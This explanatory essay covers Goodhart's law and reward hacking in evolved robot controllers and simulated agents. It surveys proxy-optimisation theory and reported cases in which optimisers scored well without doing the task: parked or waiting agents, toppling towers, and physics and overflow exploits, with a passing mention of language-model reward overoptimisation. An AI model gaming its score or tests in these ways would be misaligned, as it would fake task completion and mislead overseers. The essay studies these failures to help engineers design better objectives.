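In a simple case, selecting from more candidates first increases the gain on the goal, then brings it back to nearly zero. Suppose that the score equals the goal exactly, except that a logging fault hits one candidate in a thousand and adds anything from a hundred to many millions. The winner of 10 candidates gains 1.52 standard deviations on the goal, and the winner of 100 gains 2.27. Among 1,000 candidates, at least one fault is more likely than not, and the gain drops to about 1.2. Among 10,000, a fault is almost certain, the largest fault determines the winner, and the gain is close to zero. The search effort is wasted, but the engineer is no worse off than with a random choice. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish useless over-optimisation of this kind from harmful over-optimisation,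 and prove in their own setting that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which occurs.

Light-tailed errors no longer guarantee unlimited gains when the error depends on the goal. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which candidates within one standard deviation of the average goal value have errors with a standard deviation of 2, while all others have no error. The errors average zero at every level of the goal. Yet a very high score nearly always belongs to a candidate in this middle group with a large positive error, so the average goal value of the selected candidates cannot keep rising with the threshold. The paper says this average tends to zero, but it actually tends to one standard deviation above the population average, because candidates at the top of the middle group need the smallest errors to pass. A robot test would have this structure if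 mediocre controllers behaved erratically and good ones consistently. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured a decline in the goal value of trained language models.

None of this explains the parked robot. Its score cannot exceed 12, so there is no long tail, and its clearance is high precisely because it did not go to the goal. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents their catastrophic case, but a bounded score can still reward a bad trade-off. If clearance on the line counted only up to 1.5 m, the parked robot would score 3 − 10 = −7, but the robot that stops half a metre short would still score 2.5 and beat both robots that arrive.

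The relationship between score and goal can also reverse at high scores. Suppose that the goal value equals the score up to 2 standard deviations, then falls by one for each further standard deviation of score. A candidate that scores 1.54 has a goal value of 1.54, but one that scores 3.24 has a goal value of only 0.76. A candidate that scores 5 has a goal value of −1, which is worse than a random choice would give on average. A small test would be unlikely to reveal the reversal, because a random sample of 50 candidates contains only about one with a score above 2.

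### Features left out of the score

One reason to expect such reversals is that the things a designer values compete for a limited resource. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world as a list of valued attributes, each of which uses some of that resource. More of any attribute is better, but the objective includes only some of them. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the optimiser could raise the score by shifting some of the resource from an omitted attribute to an included one.

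Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designer values four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the objective includes only the first two attributes, none can fall below zero, and the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the first two, the total rises to 20 at 5, 5, 5 and 5, then falls to 14.1 at 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0. The objective rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1.

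Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes total value below any given level. The first condition is compactness, which requires that, for every level of value, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than that level. This usually holds because of diminishing returns, where each further unit of resource put into an attribute adds less value. The second condition is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof also assumes that the optimiser gets as close as possible to the highest attainable score.

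In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper about this model, Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong. His example has two non-negative features, x and y, with a total value of x + y and a resource limit of 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The objective contains only x, so maximising it leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0. From a start at (3, 3) the total drops from 6 to 4.25, but from (2, 2) it rises from 4 to 4.25. The lower limit on y prevents the total from falling further. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot by itself guarantee harm.

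Compactness also excludes every value function with a floor, a limit to how bad things can get. Neth passes x + y through an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends. The states keep the same ranking and the optimiser follows the same path to the same corner, but compactness no longer holds.

He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, under which some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every attainable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. An optimiser that settles on the best attainable score must then end in a worse state than it started in. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best attainable states keep some omitted feature above its minimum. The optimiser then misses the best state but may still improve on the start.

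Whether Actual Balance holds for evolved robots depends largely on the starting point. Robots with random first-generation genomes spin on the spot and drive into walls, so almost any later robot is an improvement and Actual Balance will often fail. It is more plausible when the search starts from gains that an engineer has already set sensibly by hand. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds a similar baseline into its definition of reward hacking, which occurs when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy earns less true reward than a chosen base policy. An engineer who compares the evolved robot with the hand-tuned one can therefore find reward hacking where a comparison with random controllers would show progress.

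The omitted-feature model does not describe the parked robot either, because the score on the line includes both clearance and distance but gives them the wrong weights. Neth counts wrong weights as a different kind of proxy from the one the model covers. The drone flock fits better, because its fitness function gave no credit for spare room beyond 3 m, and keeping that room conflicted with the close formation that raised the score.

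Neth also cautions that these results all concern the long run, and the model doesn't specify how fast an optimiser gets there. With only two gains to tune, it can get there quickly. The search by Benali and colleagues evaluated 50 pairs in each of 100 generations, about as many as a grid of 70 by 70 values. That many evaluations could come close to the best attainable score, whereas a search over 500 parameters may stop far from it. The small controller also limits the damage because, on the line, its two gains control only where the robot stops and how quickly it gets there, and no robot with positive gains can end up further from the goal than it started.

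### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

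The best-of-many calculation illustrates the *regressional* form. Selecting for a high score also selects for the difference between score and goal, including luck. The winning drone settings, for example, scored lower on average when the researchers simulated them again. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats this as the easiest form to handle, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Suppose that the true quality of controllers has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each trial. A controller that scores 2.0 in a single trial has an expected quality of 1.0. One that averages 1.6 over 16 trials has an expected quality of 1.5 and is the better choice. When every candidate has had the same number of trials, the correction moves every estimate toward the average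 but leaves their order unchanged.

In the *extremal* form, optimisation moves the candidates out of the range in which score and goal agreed. For example, a fitness function might reward a robot in the 2 m wide corridor for returning quickly to the centre line. Quick correction and steady driving go together up to a repulsive gain of 2.5, at which the robot corrects its whole error in one update. If the first generation contains only gains up to this value, selection favours the higher ones, and mutation can then carry the population into the range where the robot zigzags ever more widely until it hits a wall. *Embedded Agency* compares the problem to extrapolating beyond one's data and describes it as harder to anticipate than the regressional form, because the behaviour can change abruptly.

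In the *causal* form, the proxy and the goal occur together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises this as a non-causal relationship between the two. Imagine delivery robots that return to a charger after each delivery. When an engineer programs them to deliver parcels, the robots that make more deliveries spend more time at the charger. If the engineer then evolves a controller to maximise time at the charger, the winning controller will keep its robot plugged in all day.

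*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with aims of its own. If a warehouse buys whichever robot scores best in a published test room, a supplier can use a genetic algorithm to tune its robots to that room and leave them clumsy everywhere else. The adversary is the supplier, because the algorithm has no aims and no knowledge of the buyer's intentions, whereas ordinary evolved exploits can arise without any adversary.

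The boundaries between the forms are disputable. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional form does not resemble what the original law was about. The best-of-many calculation supports the second objection, since the correlation stays at 0.6 however many candidates the engineer tests. The parked robot is also hard to classify. With a weight of 2, stopping further away raises the score everywhere on the line, so the score never had a useful correlation with the goal that could collapse.

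### Scores that leave nothing to exploit

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) asks when a proxy is safe regardless of how the search proceeds. It calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if they rank some two policies in the set in opposite orders. A tie under either reward does not count as opposite. If no such pair exists, the proxy and true reward are unhackable, and moving to a policy in the set with a higher proxy score can never lower the true reward. When the goal is simply success or failure, a fitness function is hackable exactly when it is misspecified.

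Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards all three rooms equally is unhackable if their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable if they are 1, 1.5 and 3. In the second case, it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the kitchen alone, worth 3. Whether a simplification is safe depends on values that the designer may know only roughly.

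Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant and so gives no guidance. The proof relies on expected reward being a weighted sum of how often the robot takes each action in each state. If two such sums never contradict each other over a full-dimensional region of policies, they must rank all policies alike, unless one is constant. Limiting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help, because such sets still contain a full-dimensional region.

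A potential-field controller with a few gains can usually produce only a small fraction of the possible policies, so this impossibility result does not rule out a safe score for it. Another theorem in the same paper is more relevant, because a genome with a fixed number of bits encodes a finite number of controllers. For any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, the theorem proves that some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, but it does not help an engineer recognise one. Both results also assume a finite environment and rewards that add up over time, whereas robot fitness functions often use the smallest clearance in a trial or multiply several factors.

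On the line, any clearance weight c below 1 gives a higher score to the robot that stops nearer the goal, so for robots that stop at or before the goal, the score is unhackable with respect to arriving. With c = 2, a robot that doesn't arrive scores higher than one that does in all four possible comparisons.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition counts a misranked pair even if no search would encounter it. For example, a policy that solves climate change would score badly at washing dishes, but a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover it. The normal case with 30 per cent of pairs misranked is also hackable, although selection there improves performance on the goal.

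They conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice means limiting the possible policies, limiting the optimisation, or not optimising rewards at all. Liu's football robots are an example of the first approach, because their genomes cannot switch off the pull towards the target.

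## Robots that earned the score without doing the task

The parked robot on the line was the result of a calculation, but evolved controllers have done much the same thing in an experiment. In *Sooner than Expected*, Schmickl, Zahadat and Hamann (2016) looked for the simplest task on which an ordinary evolutionary algorithm fails. They tried four fitness functions and several changes to the test conditions, and plotted what the best controllers did after each change.

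### The Wankelmut task

The researchers named their task Wankelmut, a German word for switching to a new goal as soon as one reaches the old one. The agent is a simulated robot that occupies one cell in a row of cells. Each cell has a "quality" between −1 and 1, which could stand for height, light or temperature, and the quality rises from one end of the row to the other. The agent must move uphill until the quality reaches an upper threshold, then downhill until it falls to a lower threshold, and repeat this cycle until the trial ends.

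At each step the agent reads the quality of the cells to its left and right and moves by at most one cell. The simulator tracks whether the agent should be going up or down but does not give the controller this information, so the controller needs one bit of memory. A few lines of ordinary code solve the task perfectly, and that program's score was the benchmark for the evolved controllers.

Their fitness function is a weighted sum of three rewards:

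F = w_switch × R_switch + w_cum × R_cum + w_ins × R_ins

R_switch is the number of correct switches, meaning the number of times the agent reaches the threshold it should currently be seeking. R_cum takes the quality of the agent's cell at every step, multiplies it by +1 in uphill mode or −1 in downhill mode, and adds up the results. R_ins is the same product at the last step only. Both position rewards are therefore high when the agent is close to its next switch. The researchers tried four sets of weights:

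| Regime | w_switch | w_cum | w_ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cumulative | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Instant+Switch | 100 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Cumulative+Switch | 100 | 0.01 | 0 |

The researchers ran a genetic algorithm 30 times for each setting, with a population of 150 over 300 generations. Trials lasted 250 steps in most settings. The algorithm used roulette-wheel selection, kept the best genome of each generation unchanged, and mutated genomes without recombining them. The researchers evolved two kinds of controller, each with 11 neurons. One was a layered network with 41 connection weights and some feedback between neurons. The other was a continuous-time network with 143 evolvable numbers, in which any neuron can connect to any other and each has its own reaction speed.

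### Memorised paths

The first runs used the Switch regime on a single row that always rose in the same direction. Both kinds of controller quickly reached very high scores. The researchers tested the best controllers on a mirrored row, with the high end on the other side. The agents set off in the wrong direction, and after a while they stopped going back and forth. The search had mostly produced controllers that followed a fixed path for one row and made little use of their sensors.

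Schmickl and colleagues wanted a controller that follows the gradient wherever it leads, but counting switches on a single row cannot distinguish such a controller from one that has memorised a path. The memorised path can even score higher, because a controller that reads the gradient but turns a few steps late makes fewer switches than a perfectly timed path. The memorised path might still satisfy an engineer who only wanted a robot to patrol that row.

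To remove this weakness, the researchers ran every genome on both rows and compared taking the mean of the two scores with taking the minimum. Suppose one controller makes 16 correct switches on one row and none on the other, while a second makes 7 on each. The first controller scores higher on the mean (8 against 7) but lower on the minimum (0 against 7). They found that the minimum pushed the search harder towards reactive control, and they kept it for all later runs, but the desired behaviour still did not evolve.

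### Waiting just short of the threshold

Next they tried the Cumulative regime, which they expected to help the search get started because it rewards every step in the right direction, even if the agent never reaches a threshold. Both kinds of evolved controller then scored significantly higher than the hand-coded program that solves the task perfectly. The plotted paths showed that the agents did so by approaching a threshold, stopping just before it and staying there for the rest of the trial. The layered networks did this more effectively than the continuous-time ones.

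Waiting just below the upper threshold can give an agent a large advantage, even in a row of only 20 cells. The researchers computed the quality of each cell with the Gauss error function, an S-shaped curve. With thresholds of ±0.95, the last cell before the upper threshold has a quality of 0.91. An agent that starts in the middle, climbs to that cell and waits earns 0.91 at almost every step, for a total of about 225 over 250 steps.

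When a perfect agent moves one cell further, the simulator switches it to downhill mode, which changes the value of its position from +0.95 to −0.95. On the way down, the agent loses points in the upper half of the row and gains the same number in the lower half. The trip back up also adds up to zero. Only the threshold cells and the incomplete trips at the start and end of the trial contribute to its total, so it earns at most about 18. Under roulette-wheel selection, the waiting agent would be at least twelve times as likely to be picked as the perfect agent.

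The formula rewards closeness to the next switch, and making the switch moves the agent as far as possible from the one after it. Rewarding intermediate progress, known as reward shaping, does not have to change which behaviour scores best, but this formula did.

The two mixed regimes removed the exploit by rewarding switches far more than position. A correct switch earns 100 points in both, while waiting for the whole trial earns at most 0.01 under Instant+Switch and 2.5 under Cumulative+Switch.

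### Blind oscillation

The highest scores under Instant+Switch came from continuous-time networks that drove the agent quickly back and forth across the row without responding to the gradient. They set off in the wrong direction on one of the two rows. The best layered network started correctly on both rows and switched once, but never switched back. Results under Cumulative+Switch were similar.

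The 20-cell row suggests why blind oscillation scored so well even when the score was the lower of the results from two mirrored rows. A perfect agent makes 18 correct switches in 250 steps. An agent that starts in the wrong direction reaches the low end first, which earns nothing in uphill mode, and then makes each switch 14 steps late, so it totals 17. An agent that shuttles between the ends crosses both thresholds whichever end is high, so it loses only one switch by ignoring the sensors.

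In a trial of 56 steps the totals would be 4 and 3, which penalises a wrong start much more heavily. Schmickl and colleagues cut the trials to 56 steps under Cumulative+Switch in another attempt to force the controllers to react. The continuous-time networks still oscillated blindly and still outscored the layered ones. The best layered network oscillated on one row after a wrong start, and on the other it moved slowly towards the threshold and did not return.

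The researchers then tested these controllers on a row where quality was highest in the middle and low at each end. A reactive agent starting from either end should travel between that end and the middle. Some controllers did this reasonably well from one end, but none did so from both.

### Separating the exploit from the search failure

No regime produced the desired behaviour from random starting weights, but the reasons differed. Under the Cumulative regime, the hand-coded program scored lower than the evolved controllers, so the scoring formula was at fault. A more powerful search would only have found controllers that waited in better places.

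On the two mirrored rows, the perfect program scores highest under the regimes dominated by switches, because no blind path can start in the right direction on both. Evolution under these regimes produced controllers that scored lower than was possible. This was a search failure, but the scoring contributed to it. If blind oscillation earns 17 switches and perfect behaviour earns 18, perfect behaviour correctly ranks first, but a half-finished reactive controller that makes one or two switches has almost no chance against the oscillators.

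Another run supports this diagnosis. The researchers had hand-wired a layered network with one part for moving uphill, a switch that stores the current mode, and a part that combines the two. It worked on both rows but turned late on one. When they started the genetic algorithm from those weights, it removed the delay and produced optimal behaviour. The network could therefore represent the solution, and the algorithm could improve a controller that was already close to it. Starting from good weights would not fix the Cumulative formula, however, because it gives a waiting agent a higher score than a perfect one.

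Schmickl and colleagues describe the difficulty as a chicken-and-egg problem. The switch is useless until the network can move both uphill and downhill, and having both abilities is useless without the switch. They also speculate that mutations letting the network go downhill damage the connections it uses to go uphill. They therefore claim that every evolutionary method will fail on the task unless it favours modular networks or protects abilities that have already evolved. Their evidence doesn't support so broad a claim, because they tested only two kinds of network and one genetic algorithm, with a single population size and fixed mutation settings.

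### Falling instead of walking

In the Wankelmut experiment, only the controller evolved. When the body evolves too, the search has more ways to raise the score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes simulated creatures that Karl Sims evolved in the early 1990s. They were made of connected blocks, and small neural networks drove their joints. For movement on land, fitness was the average ground velocity over ten simulated seconds.

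Sims's creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, instead of evolving the limbs or snake-like motion he had hoped for. Some somersaulted to travel further. Suppose the program measures velocity at the centre of the body. A tower 4 m tall has its centre 2 m up, and when it topples, the centre lands about 2 m to the side. Over 10 seconds, that is an average of 0.2 m/s without taking a step, and a tower twice as tall scores twice as much. Growing taller therefore raises the score steadily, whereas a leg may not raise it at all until several joints move in a useful order.

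Sims's remedy was to let each creature finish falling at the start of the simulation before scoring it. Nelson and colleagues report that Macinnes and Di Paolo took the same precaution in a 2004 experiment that evolved the bodies and controllers of modular LEGO robots. Fitness in that experiment was simply the distance travelled.

Peter Krcah later bred similar creatures to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but some produced a tall tower that never moved. The score included the body's own height as well as the height gained by jumping. If the centre of gravity is halfway up the body, a 15 cm creature that jumps 7 cm scores 14.5 cm, and a motionless 30 cm tower scores 15 cm.

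Krcah then changed the measure to the greatest height reached by the block that started lowest. A static tower scores nothing on this, so the change stopped the exploit he had seen. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times as much on their jumps, which looked like a great success from the scores alone. When Krcah watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. A 70 cm pole that turns upside down lifts its foot by about 70 cm, ten times the height of a 7 cm jump.

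Both measures track a single point on the body, so a robot can score well by raising that point while another part stays near the ground. A measure based on the height of the lowest block at each moment would give low scores to both the tower and the somersault. It is unknown whether this measure would have worked, since Krcah's second measure also looked sound before he ran it.

A robot with a fixed body, such as the Khepera, cannot grow into a tower, so fixing the body removes these exploits without changing the score. Sims and Krcah could not do this because their experiments were meant to show what bodies would evolve. Some of Sims's other creatures gained speed from errors in the simulated physics, which rewording the intended goal would not have fixed.

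### What each factor of the Khepera formula excludes

Floreano and Mondada (1994) reported the original Khepera experiment in *Automatic Creation of an Autonomous Agent*. The formula for the robot's score multiplies wheel speed, straightness and distance from obstacles. They wanted the robot to explore as much as possible while avoiding obstacles. They also wanted it to calculate its own score without a camera or a person watching, so the formula uses only measurements from its own wheels and sensors.

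Without the obstacle factor, the robot at the wall gets full marks. Without the speed factor, a robot standing still on open floor gets full marks, because its wheel speeds are equal and no obstacle is near. Without the straightness factor, a robot can get full marks by spinning on the spot at full speed in the open.

The score counts speed in either direction, so the robot may drive forwards or backwards, but the straightness factor uses the difference between the wheels' signed speeds. Two wheels turning at full speed in opposite directions therefore differ by the maximum amount, and spinning scores zero. If the factor used speeds without their signs, the two wheels would count as equal, and spinning in the open would earn the maximum score.

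The square root in that factor heavily penalises small differences in wheel speed. When the speeds differ by 0.2, the robot loses 45 per cent of its score at that moment. In a similar 1996 experiment by Lund and Miglino, included in the survey by Nelson and colleagues, the formula squares the difference instead, and the same robot loses only 4 per cent. Both formulas exclude spinning on the spot, but Lund and Miglino's penalises driving in circles far less.

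Floreano and Mondada's arena made it hard for a robot to score well without doing the task, whatever the fitness formula. The arena was a looped corridor, about 80 by 50 cm on the outside and 8 to 12 cm wide, and the robot was 5.5 cm across. The walls were close enough to keep some of its sensors slightly active most of the time.

Yet researchers have left factors out of the fitness function and still got good robots. Nelson and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Ziegler and Banzhaf in which the fitness function minimised only the difference between the two wheel speeds. A robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The controllers still evolved to drive around and avoid obstacles within 160 generations, and Ziegler and Banzhaf then tested the best ones on a real robot in a small maze. Nelson and colleagues simplified some of the formulas they collected, so their version may omit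 a detail that kept the robots moving. Alternatively, the structure of the controllers may have kept them moving.

*Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* describes a later experiment in which Floreano and Mondada removed constraints they had built into the first. According to Nelson and colleagues, the new formula kept only speed and distance from obstacles. The researchers wanted the robot to return periodically to its battery charger, but instead of rewarding this directly, they gave it a simulated battery. A robot that recharged could keep moving and so had a higher average speed over a long trial, while one that spun in the open earned the maximum score only until its battery ran out. The charger stood next to a wall, where the obstacle factor lowered the score, so the robot could not score well by staying there. The robots evolved to find the charger and return to it.

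### How much of the solution the score contains

The homing experiment relied on the surroundings to reward the right behaviour, whereas a designer could also have written the steps of the solution into the formula. Nelson and colleagues sort fitness functions into seven classes by how much the designer must already know about solving the task:

| Class | What it scores | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
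| Training data | Agreement with recorded correct responses | Very high |
| Behavioural | How the robot acts | High |
| Functional incremental | A series of abilities, from simple to complex | Moderate to high |
| Tailored | How the robot acts, combined with progress on the task | Moderate |
| Environmental incremental | The same task in increasingly difficult surroundings | Moderate |
| Competitive | Performance against other evolving robots | Very low to moderate |
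| Aggregate | Whether, or how far, the robot completed the task | Very low |

Two experiments on the same task show how much the classes can differ. In both, a robot had to find a peg in an arena, pick it up and drop it outside. Nolfi (1997) used a scoring procedure so detailed that, according to the survey, it allowed only one overall solution to evolve. The resulting controllers succeeded in over 90 per cent of attempts, including on a real robot. Nakamura (2000) scored only how quickly the robot finished, but made the task harder in stages. At first the peg started in the robot's gripper, later directly in front of the robot, and finally at a random position in the arena. The best controllers performed the whole task, though only in simulation.

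Nelson and colleagues prefer functions that need less prior knowledge, because more of the robot's ability then comes from evolution and less from the designer. Their scale doesn't measure how easily a robot can exploit a score. A behavioural function with many terms can close off exploits that the designer foresees, but each term is another proxy. An aggregate function has fewer proxies, but it rewards any means of producing the result. Distance travelled is an aggregate measure if the task is just to move, so Macinnes and Di Paolo had to let their robots settle first. Nelson and colleagues note that this precaution makes the function slightly tailored, since it rules out one way of covering the distance.

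Few studies directly compare fitness functions for the same task. In 2000, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues tried four functions for a Khepera robot that had to push a box towards a light. The simplest rewarded the distance the box moved, minus half the final gap between box and robot. It included the least knowledge of the task and gave the best solutions. But all four produced reasonably competent robots, and Nelson and colleagues caution that the results were too weak statistically to generalise.

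The survey also can't show how often evolved robots fail, as its authors suspect that most attempts without a working controller never reached publication.

### What a collection of anecdotes can prove

Lehman and colleagues tried to recover some of that unpublished experience by sending a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for digital evolution researchers. They received 90 submissions and selected 32, representing the work of more than 50 researchers, for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Contributors gave first-hand accounts, which the paper describes as fact-checked, and became co-authors.

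One reliable case is enough to prove that evolution can exploit a misspecified objective, and the collection has many. They come from different decades, laboratories and simulators, so it is implausible that one team's carelessness or one faulty program explains them all. The paper links to videos of the behaviour in several cases, including Sims's and Krcah's.

The collection does not show how often evolution exploits a misspecified objective. The organisers accepted 32 of 90 submissions, and not all 32 stories are about bad objectives. The paper sorts them into four groups: misspecified fitness functions, exploited bugs in software or hardware, results better than the researchers expected, and solutions that resemble those in nature. Nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. The call also asked for stories, so researchers were less likely to submit dull exploits they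 had fixed quickly than memorable ones. Lehman and colleagues write that the most common surprise in the field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they did select, but this is a judgement based on experience, not on a count.

Measuring how often this happens would require choosing a set of experiments in advance and classifying every run. The Wankelmut study comes closer to this than the anecdotes because it has 30 runs per setting, but it plots the path of only the best controller of each kind. It does not report how many of the 30 runs ended with an agent waiting below the threshold.

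## Exploiting the simulator and the test conditions

When Sims let his creatures finish falling before he scored them, he changed the test and left the formula alone. The number that selection receives depends on both. If f is the fitness formula and S is the simulator, a genome g scores

F(g) = f(S(g, h, x₀, T))

where h is the simulator's time step, x₀ is the starting position and T is the length of the trial. Engineers tend to think hard about f and accept default values for the rest, but changing any of them can put the candidates in a different order.

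*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the broader machine-learning sequel to the 2018 collection of anecdotes, draws the boundary of the objective differently. It separates flawed objectives from flawed environments, in which the formula may be right but the simulated world allows an unintended way to satisfy it. The distinction helps with repairs, since a good formula needs no rewriting, but it makes no difference to the search, which receives only F(g).

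### Trial length, boundaries and stopping rules

A 4 m tower that topples 2 m to the side averages 0.2 m/s over Sims's ten-second trial, beating a creature that walks at 0.15 m/s. In a 20-second trial, the tower covers no more ground after it falls, so it averages only 0.1 m/s and loses to the walking creature.

Agents can also exploit a missing boundary. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek between two teams trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy according to the rewards it earns during trials. The first version of the arena had no edges, so the hiders, who had a head start, picked up a wall and ran away behind it for the rest of the game. The researchers then enclosed the arena and added a penalty for leaving it.

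A stopping rule can enforce part of the intended goal without anyone noticing. Trials of simulated humanoids usually end when the torso drops below a set height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. Batra and colleagues removed this rule while searching for varied gaits. They classified gaits by the proportion of time each foot touched the ground, and had assumed this could not be zero. The humanoid dropped to the floor and slid along on its hips, with its feet off the ground nearly all the time.

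A fixed order of events can also provide a shortcut. Lehman and colleagues recount an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune in which simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The program always alternated the two. The best networks ignored most of their sensory input and ate every second object, much as the Wankelmut agents had memorised a path. Randomising the order solved the problem.

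### Free energy from integration error

A simulator calculates motion in small time steps. At each step it works out the forces and speeds, treats them as constant until the next step, and moves everything accordingly. Sims's simulator first used the Euler method, the simplest version of this, which worked well for ordinary motion.

Suppose a body part swings back and forth as if on a spring, with displacement x and speed v. The Euler method updates them as

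x_new = x + hv

v_new = v − hω²x

where ω is 2π times the number of swings per second. The energy of the swing is proportional to v² + ω²x², which should stay constant without friction or a motor. Substituting the new values makes the cross terms cancel and leaves the old energy multiplied by 1 + h²ω². Every step therefore adds a little energy from nowhere.

With a time step of one millisecond, a part that swings once a second gains about 4 per cent in energy each second, which water drag would easily hide. A part that swings ten times a second multiplies its energy by about 51 each second. The growth rate rises with the square of the frequency, so each small increase in twitching speed yields more energy, and selection can favour faster twitching step by step. Sims's swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic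 speeds.

His jumping creatures exploited a separate fault in the collision code. When two corners of a creature's body touched in a certain way, the error threw it into the air.

### Bodies that sink into the ground

Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots built from cells, in a simulator that adjusted its time step automatically to save computation. It treated bodies with many cells as less stable and simulated them in finer steps. The accuracy of the simulation therefore depended on body size, which was evolving.

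A long time step can let a simulated cell gain energy by hitting the ground. For example, a 10-gram cell that is 1 mm above the ground and falling at 0.5 m/s moves 5 mm in a step of 0.01 seconds, so it ends up 4 mm below the surface without having met any resistance. If the simulator pushes back with 0.5 newtons for each millimetre of depth, the push is 2 newtons. Over the next step this adds 2 m/s upwards, and the cell leaves the ground at 1.5 m/s, with three times the speed it arrived with and nine times the kinetic energy. With a step of one millisecond, the same rule slows the cell gradually, and it leaves at about 0.5 m/s.

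The robots evolved bodies of only a few cells, which gave the simulation a long time step. Lehman and colleagues report that the robots vibrated against the ground and drifted quickly across it. To stop this, the researchers raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulation calculated its time step.

### A force too large to store

In 1997, Feldt evolved control software for a simulated brake on an aircraft carrier. The landing aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software sets the pressure on the drums. A good controller stops the aircraft quickly while keeping the forces on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot low.

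A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of memory. A 16-bit whole number, for example, runs from 0 to 65,535, and adding 1 to the maximum returns it to 0. Something similar happened to the force on the cable in Feldt's simulation. Braking harder lowered the score until the force became too large to store. The simulator then recorded the force as zero and gave a perfect score for low stress, even though the recommended landing would have torn the aircraft apart.

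Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, so he became suspicious when near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator's physics. The experience later led him to propose using evolution to test software.

### Stepping over a wall

A potential-field robot can pass through a wall even when the simulator's arithmetic is correct. Suppose the simulator tests for collisions every 0.1 seconds. At 2 m/s the robot moves 0.2 m between tests, so it can cross a wall 0.1 m thick between one test and the next. If the robot is a point and the tests fall at random places along its path, the simulator misses half of all crossings. For a robot 5 cm across, the wall is in effect 0.15 m thick, and the simulator misses a quarter of crossings.

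Repulsion would normally keep the robot from crossing the wall. In Khatib's formula with a range of 2 m, the repulsive force 10 cm from the wall is 950 times the repulsive gain, so the robot can cross only if the gain is almost zero. A search that rewards short routes will favour such gains once some crossings go unpenalised.

A fixed starting point makes this exploit reliable. Suppose a robot with no repulsion starts 10 m from its goal, and a wall occupies the stretch from 5.0 to 5.1 m from the start. With an attractive gain of 0.40, the remaining distance shrinks by 4 per cent between collision tests, and the robot is at 5.004 m, inside the wall, at the seventeenth test. With a gain of 0.42, it is at 4.967 m at the sixteenth test and 5.178 m at the seventeenth, so it passes through the wall in every trial without registering a collision.

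Testing every 0.04 seconds would catch both robots but require two and a half times as many collision tests, and a robot moving at 3 m/s could still pass through the wall between tests. The engineer also has to limit the speed or make the simulator test the whole path between one position and the next.

### A normal fitness curve and a flying robot

These faults may not show in the scores. *EC surprising us again* (2026), a post from a laboratory at the University of Tsukuba, describes a student's project on evolving virtual soft robots. The supervisor asked the student to begin with a simple task and a standard genetic algorithm. The best fitness rose over the generations and levelled off, as expected in a successful run.

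The supervisor knew that the task was tricky and asked for a video of the winner. The video showed the robot exploiting a bug in the simulated physics to fly away. The fitness curve had given no warning, because selection improves an exploit just as it improves a legitimate gait. In Feldt's case, the suspiciously fast success was a warning sign. The post does not identify the bug, and one case is not enough to estimate how often such exploits occur.

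### When the controller meets a real robot

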